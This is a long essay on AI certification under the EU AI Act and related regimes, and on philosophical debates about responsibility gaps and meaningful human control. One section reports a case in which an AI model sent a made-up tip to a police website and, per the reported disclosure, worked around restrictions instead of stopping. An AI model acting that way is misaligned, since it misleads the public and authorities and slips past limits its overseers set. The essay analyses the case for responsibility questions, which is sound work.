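For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts about certification and tools that explain a model's decisions. The experts had used these tools successfully to find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand their data, but had little faith in the tools as proof of safety. Different tools can give different explanations of the same decision, and some give a new explanation on each run. Several experts thought the tools should play at most a minor role in certification. Others wanted to include them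 as one small piece of evidence because they uncover faults.

Two of the experts raised a more basic problem. Certification bodies normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume the evidence is correct. But an explanation can be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest, and a dishonest manufacturer can produce almost any explanation. Certification bodies would therefore have to examine how the manufacturer generated the explanation, which requires expertise that many of them lack.

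Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer need not follow from that reasoning, even though it looks like an explanation. *BEAVER* includes a method for measuring how often the answer does follow.

Assessors can still use explanations to decide what to test. If SHAP flags the postcode, they can change the postcode on a few hundred applications and see whether the decisions change. If SHAP flags nothing suspicious, they have learned much less, because the tool may have missed the problem.

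## When does the law require certification?

The EU AI Act classifies the sorting tool as a high-risk system, but its provider does not need a certificate to sell it. The Act requires a conformity assessment for every high-risk system, and for most of them the provider does the assessment itself. An independent body takes part only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain products, such as medical devices. Providers do not have to comply yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

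### Which systems are high-risk?

Some systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. The Act's Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI that is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, is high-risk if the listed law requires a third party to assess the product. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, includes a new limit on this rule. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

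Other systems are high-risk because of their use. The Act lists these uses under eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement (*Annex III*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Employment includes software that screens CVs, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that this covers AI agents too.

A provider can claim an exemption if a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these exemptions are narrow under the Commission's draft guidelines. The exemptions never apply to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work. The sorting tool profiles people, so its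 provider cannot avoid the Act by arguing that recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, as employers in New York could with the city's audit law.

### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system. Article 17 also requires the company to have a quality management system, which means documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. European standards bodies are writing standards for most of these articles.

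| Article | What it requires | Matching European standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Finding foreseeable risks and reducing them to an acceptable level | Risk management |
| 10 | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, examined for bias | Dataset quality; bias management |
| 11 | Technical documentation | No separate standard |
| 12 to 14 | Logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight | Trustworthiness framework, part 1 |
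| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Trustworthiness framework, part 2; cybersecurity |
| 17 | A quality management system | Quality management (published October 2026) |

Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Providers set the threshold themselves, but a provider who measured an accuracy of 68% and then chose a minimum of 60% would break this rule.

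AI agents may have trouble meeting the requirements. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts during use in ways nobody can trace. As of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents.

### Who carries out the assessment?

The usual procedure is internal control, a self-assessment that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out in three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It compares its technical documentation with the requirements. Finally, it confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. No outsider has to see any of this before the sale. All listed uses except biometrics follow this procedure, so it applies to the sorting tool.

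The Act's list, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers three kinds of biometric system: remote identification of people, categorisation by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. Systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be do not count as remote identification.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. Common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can issue itself, may take the place of standards. The provider must use a notified body in any of these cases:

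- There are no harmonised standards and no common specifications.
- There is a harmonised standard, but the provider has not applied it, or has applied only part of it.
- There are common specifications in place of missing standards, but the provider has not applied them.
- The EU has published a standard with a restriction. In this case, the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part.

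If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The emotion recogniser from the film installation belongs to this group. Most of the standards are still missing, so a company that sold such a system under these rules today would need a notified body to assess it. Once the standards exist, a provider who applies them in full can do the assessment itself, so certification will be compulsory less often.

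The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes how a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. If the training data are inadequate, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying.

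After either procedure, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for meeting the requirements, and keeps it for ten years. It then adds the CE marking, familiar from toys and electrical goods, and enters most listed systems in an EU database. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the CE marking. The sorting tool's marking would have no such number, because the provider alone would assess the tool.

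### Why the standards matter

A company cannot easily tell whether its data are "sufficiently representative". Harmonised standards are meant to turn such phrases into steps that a company can follow and an assessor can check. They are voluntary, but if a provider follows one, authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not (the "presumption of conformity"). A standard has this effect only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

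The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. In early 2026, most of the standards were still confidential working drafts. CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed standards directly after a positive vote in the public consultation, skipping a later stage, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

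By October, only the quality management standard had come out. It helps a provider comply with Article 17, but following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or that its training data are representative.

### The Digital Omnibus

The missing standards were one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, nine days before the rules for listed uses were due to apply.

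| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals, which explain an EU law's reasons, also mention that member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act relies on. Without these and the standards, compliance would have cost companies much more than expected. This is a reasonable argument for a delay, since a provider of a biometric system might have needed a notified body when none was available.

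But the delay also enlarges the group of systems that may never need an assessment. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply remains exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. If the provider first sells version 2.1 of the sorting tool in November 2027, private employers can keep buying it for years without a conformity assessment. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

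The Omnibus also moves machinery to its own sector's law, the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The recitals give as reasons the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and the special nature of machinery. Until the sector has AI standards of its own, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

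Finally, the Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for any third-party assessments required for the systems it supervises. It supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, and the provider pays. This will probably affect mainly biometric systems, because the other listed uses don't need a third-party assessment and the AI Office doesn't supervise most AI in regulated products.

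### Do product procedures suit AI?

AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment required by that product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added, so manufacturers avoid a separate procedure. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped these procedures across the product laws and found that many do not suit AI. All four authors work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but write in their own name.

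They first object to the classification. AI in a product is high-risk only if the law covering that product requires third-party assessment, and most of these laws were written without AI in mind. A learned component can make a product more dangerous without changing its legal category. Custom-made medical devices are the most serious case. EU law exempts most of them from third-party assessment, including some software whose mistakes could kill a patient. AI in these exempt devices is therefore not classified as high-risk, and Articles 9 to 15 do not apply to it.

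Jacobs and colleagues also object to the procedures. In one common combination, a notified body examines a product's design, usually with a specimen, and the manufacturer then checks that later units match it. This works well for a helmet, which stays much the same after it leaves the factory. A machine-learning system can become less accurate or more biased in use, and neither check would reveal this. They therefore want assessors to examine both the system and the manufacturer's quality management, and to keep checking after the sale.

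The Omnibus largely meets this second objection. An earlier draft would have added an assessment of quality management but removed a requirement to check the technical documentation. The final text requires both and adds periodic audits, but custom-made medical devices are still exempt. An accreditation body's staff have an interest in more third-party assessment because it would bring the body work, but this gap follows directly from the wording of the two laws.

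### The case for self-assessment

The European Commission's *Recital 125* explains why the EU lets most providers assess themselves. Professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but the listed uses involve different risks. A laboratory that is good at testing lifts may know little about discrimination in hiring. If it had to certify hiring tools anyway, employers might trust its certificates too much. The recital presents self-assessment as suitable "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend third-party assessment to other listed uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

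High-risk systems can do serious damage, so the case for self-assessment depends on whether authorities catch and punish providers who break the rules. New York's enforcement of its audit law is a discouraging example, but European authorities have two advantages. They can demand a provider's documentation, and they will be able to see in the EU database which tools are on the market. They still need enough staff to read the documentation and test the systems.

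### Aircraft, medical devices and cars

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars usually approve a whole product for a defined use, and they examine the learned component as one part of it.

In **aviation**, public authorities approve designs before anyone may fly them commercially. The AI Act's assessment procedures do not apply to aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The Omnibus extends this duty to more parts of aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposal for detailed AI rules in November 2025. It covers ethics, how developers show that a learned system is reliable, and how people work with the system.

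For **medical devices** in the US, the FDA reviews the evidence itself. IDx-DR, the system that detects eye disease, had to pass a trial, but most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers describe their training data and report how well the device works for different groups of patients. In the EU, notified bodies do the review. They assess all but the lowest-risk devices, with some exceptions, such as custom-made devices.

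Car makers in the EU need approval from a public authority for each type of vehicle. For fully automated vehicles, EU rules from 2022 require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports after release. A draft UN regulation on automated driving, which a working party endorsed in January 2026, has similar elements. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate and order recalls afterwards. A self-driving car therefore needs no federal certificate, although some states require permits.

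### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea encourages certification without requiring it. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as medicine, hiring and lending. Companies must make an effort to have such systems verified or certified in advance, but can sell them without a certificate. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to certified products. This could create some of the demand that voluntary schemes have lacked, at least among companies that sell to the state.

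## Can it happen that nobody is responsible?

The declaration that the sorting tool's provider signs under the EU AI Act identifies the company for authorities to contact, but it doesn't establish whether anyone deserves blame if the tool rejects the best applicant. Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it (the control condition) and could have foreseen it (the knowledge condition). A driver who has an unexpected stroke at the wheel meets neither condition, so nobody blames her for the crash. When a learned system does harm, it may be that nobody involved could have controlled or foreseen it either.

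### The argument for a gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The maker and the operator of a learning machine can neither control nor foresee its particular actions.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for those actions.

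Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), introduced the term and argued for the first two premises. With ordinary machines, he writes, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. If you burn down your house with a candle, you had control, so you are responsible. If the candle explodes, control and responsibility lie with the manufacturer, because no user expects candles to explode.

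Matthias's example of a learning machine is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to its traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. He also imagines a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child.

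Nobody can find a mistake in a neural network by reading its rules, the way programmers can with ordinary software. A system that keeps learning while in use also has to try things that turn out badly, so Matthias regards some errors as a condition of learning, not a product defect.

He does not argue for the third premise, since he is concerned with the human side. Robert Sparrow argued for it in *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper on autonomous weapons that Oimann and Tollon discuss in detail in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. Sparrow considers who could be responsible for a war crime by such a weapon. The programmers could not predict what it would learn. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose its targets. The weapon itself could be responsible only if it had an inner life about as complex as a person's and could express it in ways that make moral demands on other people.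 So the weapon is autonomous enough to excuse the humans, but not enough to be responsible itself. This is part of why Sparrow called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

### What exactly is missing?

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a case where people have a robust intuition that someone should bear a certain amount of responsibility, but the leading theories allow them to assign less. So a gap can exist even when some people are partly responsible. If a storm destroys a house, there is no gap, because most people accept that nobody is to blame. The argument above therefore also needs the premise that somebody ought to be responsible for what the machine did.

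On this definition, responsibility gaps existed before AI. Da Silva describes a committee of three that will cut workers' pay to fund safety measures only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. Suppose each member says no to a different question. Every question then passes by two votes to one and the workers lose pay, although all three members opposed the cut and have voting records that show it.

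In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people debating the responsibility gap have mixed up several problems because "responsibility" has several meanings.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash of an automated car that no driver, programmer or regulator could have predicted or prevented |
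| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to each other | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque system |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify a decision to the public | Private contractors who could not or would not say why their software made mistakes with welfare benefits in some US states |
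| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | A manager who sincerely believes that her product's effects on users' privacy are not her concern |

Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with the gap in culpability. Learning systems make it worse, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies produced it long before such systems existed. The other gaps often have causes that have little to do with machine learning, such as trade secrets, outsourcing or poorly trained people.

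Da Silva doubts that all four gaps belong under one name, since a remedy for one can leave another unsolved. A better explanation tool might help the doctor talk to her patient, but it would not provide anyone to blame for the car crash. A certification assessor can check whether a company keeps records, explains decisions and trains its staff, so an audit can at least partly address three of the gaps, but it cannot supply someone to blame where there is no one.

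### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported the case that October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of the cases Anthropic described, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

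Nobody at Anthropic appears to have wanted the tip, written it or picked the website, so the case looks like a good candidate for a responsibility gap. Whether it is one depends on what each party controlled and could foresee.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The text of the tip and the step of sending it | Perhaps that someone would read the tip, if "foresee" applies to a model at all |
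| The staff who ran it | Its task, its access to live websites and any checks on its actions | That it might send something false to a real website, but hardly this tip |
| Anthropic's management | The rules for such work, the effort put into reviewing logs, and when to inform outsiders | That some models would misbehave and that slow reviews would delay discovery |
| The police | How they screen tips | That some tips are false, whoever sends them |

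Premise 2 is true of the tip itself, since an engineer could not have guessed that the model would make up information about a murder in Philadelphia. But it is false of the internet access that made the tip possible. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and if it could do that in October, it could have done so in June. To see the danger, the staff only needed to know that websites have forms, that models fill in forms, and that models sometimes make things up.

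That does not yet show that anyone deserves blame. Testing a model on the live web can be worthwhile, and a careful team might have judged the risk small. To settle this, we would need to know the restrictions the team had set, the results of earlier tests, and how closely anyone was watching.

Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". This case is simpler because reviewing logs and informing the people affected are ordinary human tasks, and no learning machine took them out of anyone's control. If there was fault, it lies with whoever should have arranged for faster reviews, even if outsiders cannot tell who that was.

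If the tip had named an innocent man and detectives had arrested him, he would have wanted more than an apology for slow paperwork. He might have felt that somebody should answer for the lie. The following replies differ mainly in the answer he would get.

### Responsibility for taking the risk

One reply to Matthias is that someone can be responsible because of an earlier decision. In Oimann and Tollon's summary, Johannes Himmelreich grants that a commander does not control which people an autonomous weapon kills. But the commander decides whether to use the weapon, and so controls the risk that it will kill the wrong people. Similarly, a person who drives home drunk has little control by the time a child runs into the road, but we still blame him because he had control when he decided to drive.

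Foresight can work the same way. In the test from the first section, the sorting tool rejected 75 of 500 qualified women. Its provider cannot say which qualified women it will reject next year, but knows that it will reject about 15 in every 100. Even a rare failure becomes likely over enough tasks. If an AI agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 web tasks, the chance of at least one harmful action over 10,000 independent tasks is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. Its developer can be almost certain that harm will occur without knowing in which task.

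Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors and so no useful answer to the question of responsibility. He dismisses it too quickly. The figure cannot make anyone responsible for a particular wait in the way that pressing the wrong button would, but the manufacturer and the building's owner can learn from it how much risk they are accepting, and people can be to blame for accepting too much.

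In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point and adds that there might have been no safe alternative. His conclusion likewise relies on the claim that society cannot do without learning machines. They may be indispensable for planetary exploration, but an employer can use a recruiter instead of the sorting tool, and Anthropic could evidently run its evaluations without live internet access, at least for a while.

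A better objection to tracing responsibility back starts with two hospitals that introduce the same diagnostic system with the same care. At one, the system misses a cancer and the patient dies, while at the other nothing goes wrong. If managers are responsible only for the risk they took, the managers of both hospitals deserve the same judgment. The patient's family may feel that this judgment leaves out the death, and on Da Silva's definition, that feeling makes this a responsibility gap if it is robust.

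If the risk was unreasonable, someone is to blame, and most people will not mind that the blame is officially for the risk rather than the death. If the risk was reasonable, the death is more like an accident. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take this view. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI, provided its makers reduce the risk as far as technically feasible and no group bears an unfair share of it.

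Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that this reasoning comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers have long-established standards for due care with a bridge, but people still disagree about what due care means for AI, and most of the European standards that should define it are unfinished. If a standard is weak, meeting it is a weak excuse for a provider. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems for meaningful human control, so that the systems' behaviour responds to human reasons.

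Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue instead in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps, because a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the real danger is a control gap, where a machine's control over its own behaviour falls short of what would keep the risk morally acceptable. This view suits certification well, because someone can examine a machine's control beforehand instead of looking for a culprit afterwards. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and for whom, which is the hard question from the third section.

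### Too many responsible people?

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be wrong to blame the driver, but most people would be appalled if he shrugged and told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

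Kiener concludes that the driver owes the parents an answer, which means acknowledging his part in the death, explaining what happened from his side and assuring them that he takes such harm seriously. Kiener calls this strict answerability. In his view, a person is answerable in this way, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

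His argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promised to take your children to the beach but could not go, your reason for going becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting people. He did what the duty required and hit someone anyway, so the next best thing is to answer for it.

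Many people meet these conditions when an AI system does harm. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that lets a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Together, the software and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, and so must the testers, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed to it. In Kiener's view, a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too.

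He admits that this abundance is a problem, because nobody has time to demand answers from hundreds of people and picking out a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that suitable people could solve this by stepping forward and taking responsibility, which gives others permission to hold them answerable without injustice.

Critics can object that Kiener doesn't answer the question Matthias and Sparrow asked, which was whom to blame. The child's parents could receive many sincere explanations and still find nobody who did wrong. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. The movements of the planets, for example, leave no responsibility gap, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. He asks what purpose further blame would serve if victims get honest answers and those answers lead to blame wherever they reveal a fault.

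The usual response is that blame makes people careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about culpability gaps partly for this reason, since people who can always find an excuse have less incentive to prevent harm. This is a reason to look for hidden faults, which Kiener's inquiries would help with. It doesn't justify blaming people who took every reasonable precaution. Kiener's reply therefore answers the claim that society needs more blame, but not the simpler claim that nobody deserves blame and that this is hard to accept.

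Kiener's example also suggests that the trouble may come from the number of people involved. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little, it can be difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to this problem or to the question of whether groups can be responsible, depending on how one understands the agency of AI systems.

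If this is right, AI needs no special theory of responsibility, and remedies that work for companies should also work for AI, such as clear job descriptions, records of who approved what, and treating the company itself as a responsible party. The Philadelphia case fits this view quite well. We may never learn which employee was responsible, but those who believe that organisations can deserve blame can easily name Anthropic.

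The reduction is less convincing when few people are involved. A hobbyist might build an AI agent alone, run it on her own computer and find that it has sent threatening messages to a stranger. She has no colleagues to share the responsibility with and no organisation behind her. Whether she is to blame depends on what she could have foreseen and prevented, which is the question Matthias raised.

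### Would a gap be a bad thing?

Peter Königs has challenged people who worry about responsibility gaps to explain why a gap would matter. The most plausible answer is that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it. Königs points out that a manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious remains blameworthy, however autonomous the system is. A gap can therefore arise only where everyone behaved well, and then there is no bad behaviour to discourage.

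Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), answers that a responsibility gap is bad by definition. Someone who said that a calamity had occurred but was not a problem would not have understood the word "calamity". He argues that because being able to assign responsibility is good, being unable to assign it must be bad. If Matthias had called the gap "the responsibility problem", he adds, nobody would have accepted that it existed and denied that it was a problem.

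This does not answer the challenge. A choice of words cannot show that something is harmful, and Da Silva notes that "gap" can describe a mismatch between theory and intuition while leaving open how bad the mismatch is. Being able to assign responsibility is useful when somebody has done wrong, but it does not follow that something is lost when nobody has.

Champagne's second argument concerns autonomy. If a robot really makes its own decisions, he says, its maker has no more say in them than parents have in the decisions of their adult children. Königs then cannot ask the maker to foresee and limit the harm, and even a perfectly ethical company could not prevent it. But Champagne also says that only this strict kind of autonomy, which resembles free will, creates responsibility gaps, and that nobody has yet built robots that have it. If so, neither the sorting tool nor the model that wrote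 the false tip creates one. He also grants that a company can decline to release such a robot, or accept the consequences before releasing it, which gives the company a good deal of control.

John Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome. According to Da Silva's summary, Danaher reasons that every option in a moral dilemma harms someone, and whoever chooses has to live with it. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. If a machine makes the choice, no doctor has to live with having let one of them die, and the machine does not suffer from having chosen. Danaher thinks that leaving the choice to a machine is sometimes, though not always, the best option, even if nobody is then responsible for the death.

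The hospital would probably not be rid of the choice. Somebody has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first, and that person makes the tragic choice for every future pair of patients. This may still be an improvement, because a committee can discuss such a rule calmly and in public. But then the benefit comes from deciding early and openly, and the people who set the rule can answer for it.

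### The "Accountability Horizon" theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that responsibility gaps are unavoidable once AI systems become autonomous enough. Their model covers groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, such as traders and trading programs. For each type of outcome, it divides responsibility into shares, which AI agents may hold as well as people. The shares have to satisfy four axioms:

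1. **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
2. **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given their own action and what they knew.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop, in which people react to AI agents and the agents react to people. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and *n* the number of people and agents in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, nobody in the loop can foresee the result with a probability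 above 1 − *a*. The second axiom then limits every share to that figure:

sum of all shares ≤ n × (1 − a)

The fourth axiom requires the sum to be 1, which is impossible if *n* × (1 − *a*) is less than 1. The axioms therefore conflict whenever:

a > 1 − 1 ÷ n

In Tibebu and Shemtaga's example of a trading firm, the smallest loop has three members, so the limit on the programs' autonomy is about 0.67. If autonomy rises to 0.70, each member can bear at most 0.30 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.90, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The researchers conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot close this gap unless they also reduce the programs' autonomy. If that were true, no certificate could close it either.

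But the axioms conflict in much simpler cases. Suppose a man loads three of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, and fires at someone, who dies. He knew the probability of this was 50%, so the second axiom limits his share of the responsibility to one half. He acted alone, so the fourth axiom requires his share to be 1. According to the axioms, half of the responsibility belongs to nobody, though the case involves no AI or feedback loop and the man is clearly to blame. If he had loaded only one bullet, the second axiom would limit his share to a sixth.

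The revolver example is also a counterexample to Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that groups without such loops can always satisfy the axioms. Their proof of this claim assumes that the probabilities add up to at least 1, but in the shooter's case the total is less than 1.

The theorem largely assumes what it is meant to show. The second axiom is Matthias's knowledge condition in numerical form, and the measure of autonomy adds his claim that nobody can predict a learning machine. These two assumptions yield a gap almost immediately when combined with the demand that someone must bear all of the responsibility. Anyone who already disagreed with Matthias will reject one of the axioms. Himmelreich can reject the second, since a person who takes a 10% risk of killing someone, just for fun, may be fully to blame if the death occurs. Kiener can reject the fourth, because if Carol and Dan are each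 fully answerable for the crash, their shares add up to 2.

One step of the proof is also doubtful, because unpredictable actions do not always lead to unpredictable outcomes. Even if nobody can predict how a trading program will act, everybody may know that the firm is 90% likely to lose money that day.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent. They also note that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as in some traditions that see responsibility as collective.

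### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because it rests on an older disagreement. On one view, facts about capacities such as control and knowledge determine who is responsible, and people should direct their blame accordingly. The other view, which goes back to Peter Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), starts from reactions such as resentment and gratitude, and holds that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of them.

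Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by these views. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who believe in gaps, start from capacities, as do Himmelreich, Danaher and Steven Kraaijeveld, who are sceptical. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from people's practices and see no gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in a gap, which makes sense, because if responsibility depends on how people hold one another responsible, people can adapt those practices to a new technology.

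The diagnosis explains why some of these authors talk past each other, but not the dispute between Sparrow and Himmelreich. They agree on what responsibility is but disagree about whether control over a risk is enough for it. Their disagreement matters more for certification, because a certificate is mainly a statement about risk.

If practices do matter, then it matters whom people actually blame. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had a humanoid robot run a scavenger hunt with 40 students. The robot wrongly told each of them that they had found too few objects to win a $20 prize. About two thirds held the robot morally accountable to some degree. On average, the students held it less accountable than they would a person, but more accountable than a vending machine.

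Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) tested Sparrow's example, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, on people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

Such findings are awkward for both sides. Those who start from capacities have to explain why so many people mistakenly blame robots, while those who start from practices have to consider whether blaming robots is correct, which Oimann and Tollon note hardly anyone has been willing to defend. Those who start from practices can answer that a reaction must also be fitting. Someone who mistakes a floating branch for a snake is really afraid, but the fear isn't fitting because the branch is not dangerous. Similarly, it makes little sense to resent a weapon that cannot understand or regret what it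 did.

In practice, the more worrying result is that participants excused the humans. Danaher has warned that when people want to punish someone and find no suitable target, they may settle on a scapegoat. A machine is a convenient scapegoat for its makers because it has no reputation to defend and cannot point to the people who decided to use it. An employer who tells a rejected applicant that "the system decided" may receive little blame, even if he chose the tool, saw its error rate and told his recruiters not to reread the applications it rejected.

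## Can human control be certified?

An employer could not so easily blame "the system" if a certificate showed that people controlled it. According to Matthias, responsibility gaps arise where nobody has control, so a certification scheme could try to prevent them by requiring human control as well as accuracy. Assessors would then need to know what counts as control.

This requirement is usually called meaningful human control. The NGO Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), and it still has no universally accepted definition.

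### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that a person can be "in the loop" and control very little, for example if she only presses a button when a light goes on. They therefore propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. In one of their examples, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but relied on the snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The sorting tool would fail in the same way if it favoured certain postcodes when the employer wanted people who can drive a forklift.

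The reasons need not be those of the person using the system. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even if its passenger would rather speed.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the condition. The same could easily happen with the sorting tool if its developers knew the error rates but the manager who approved it had never seen them.

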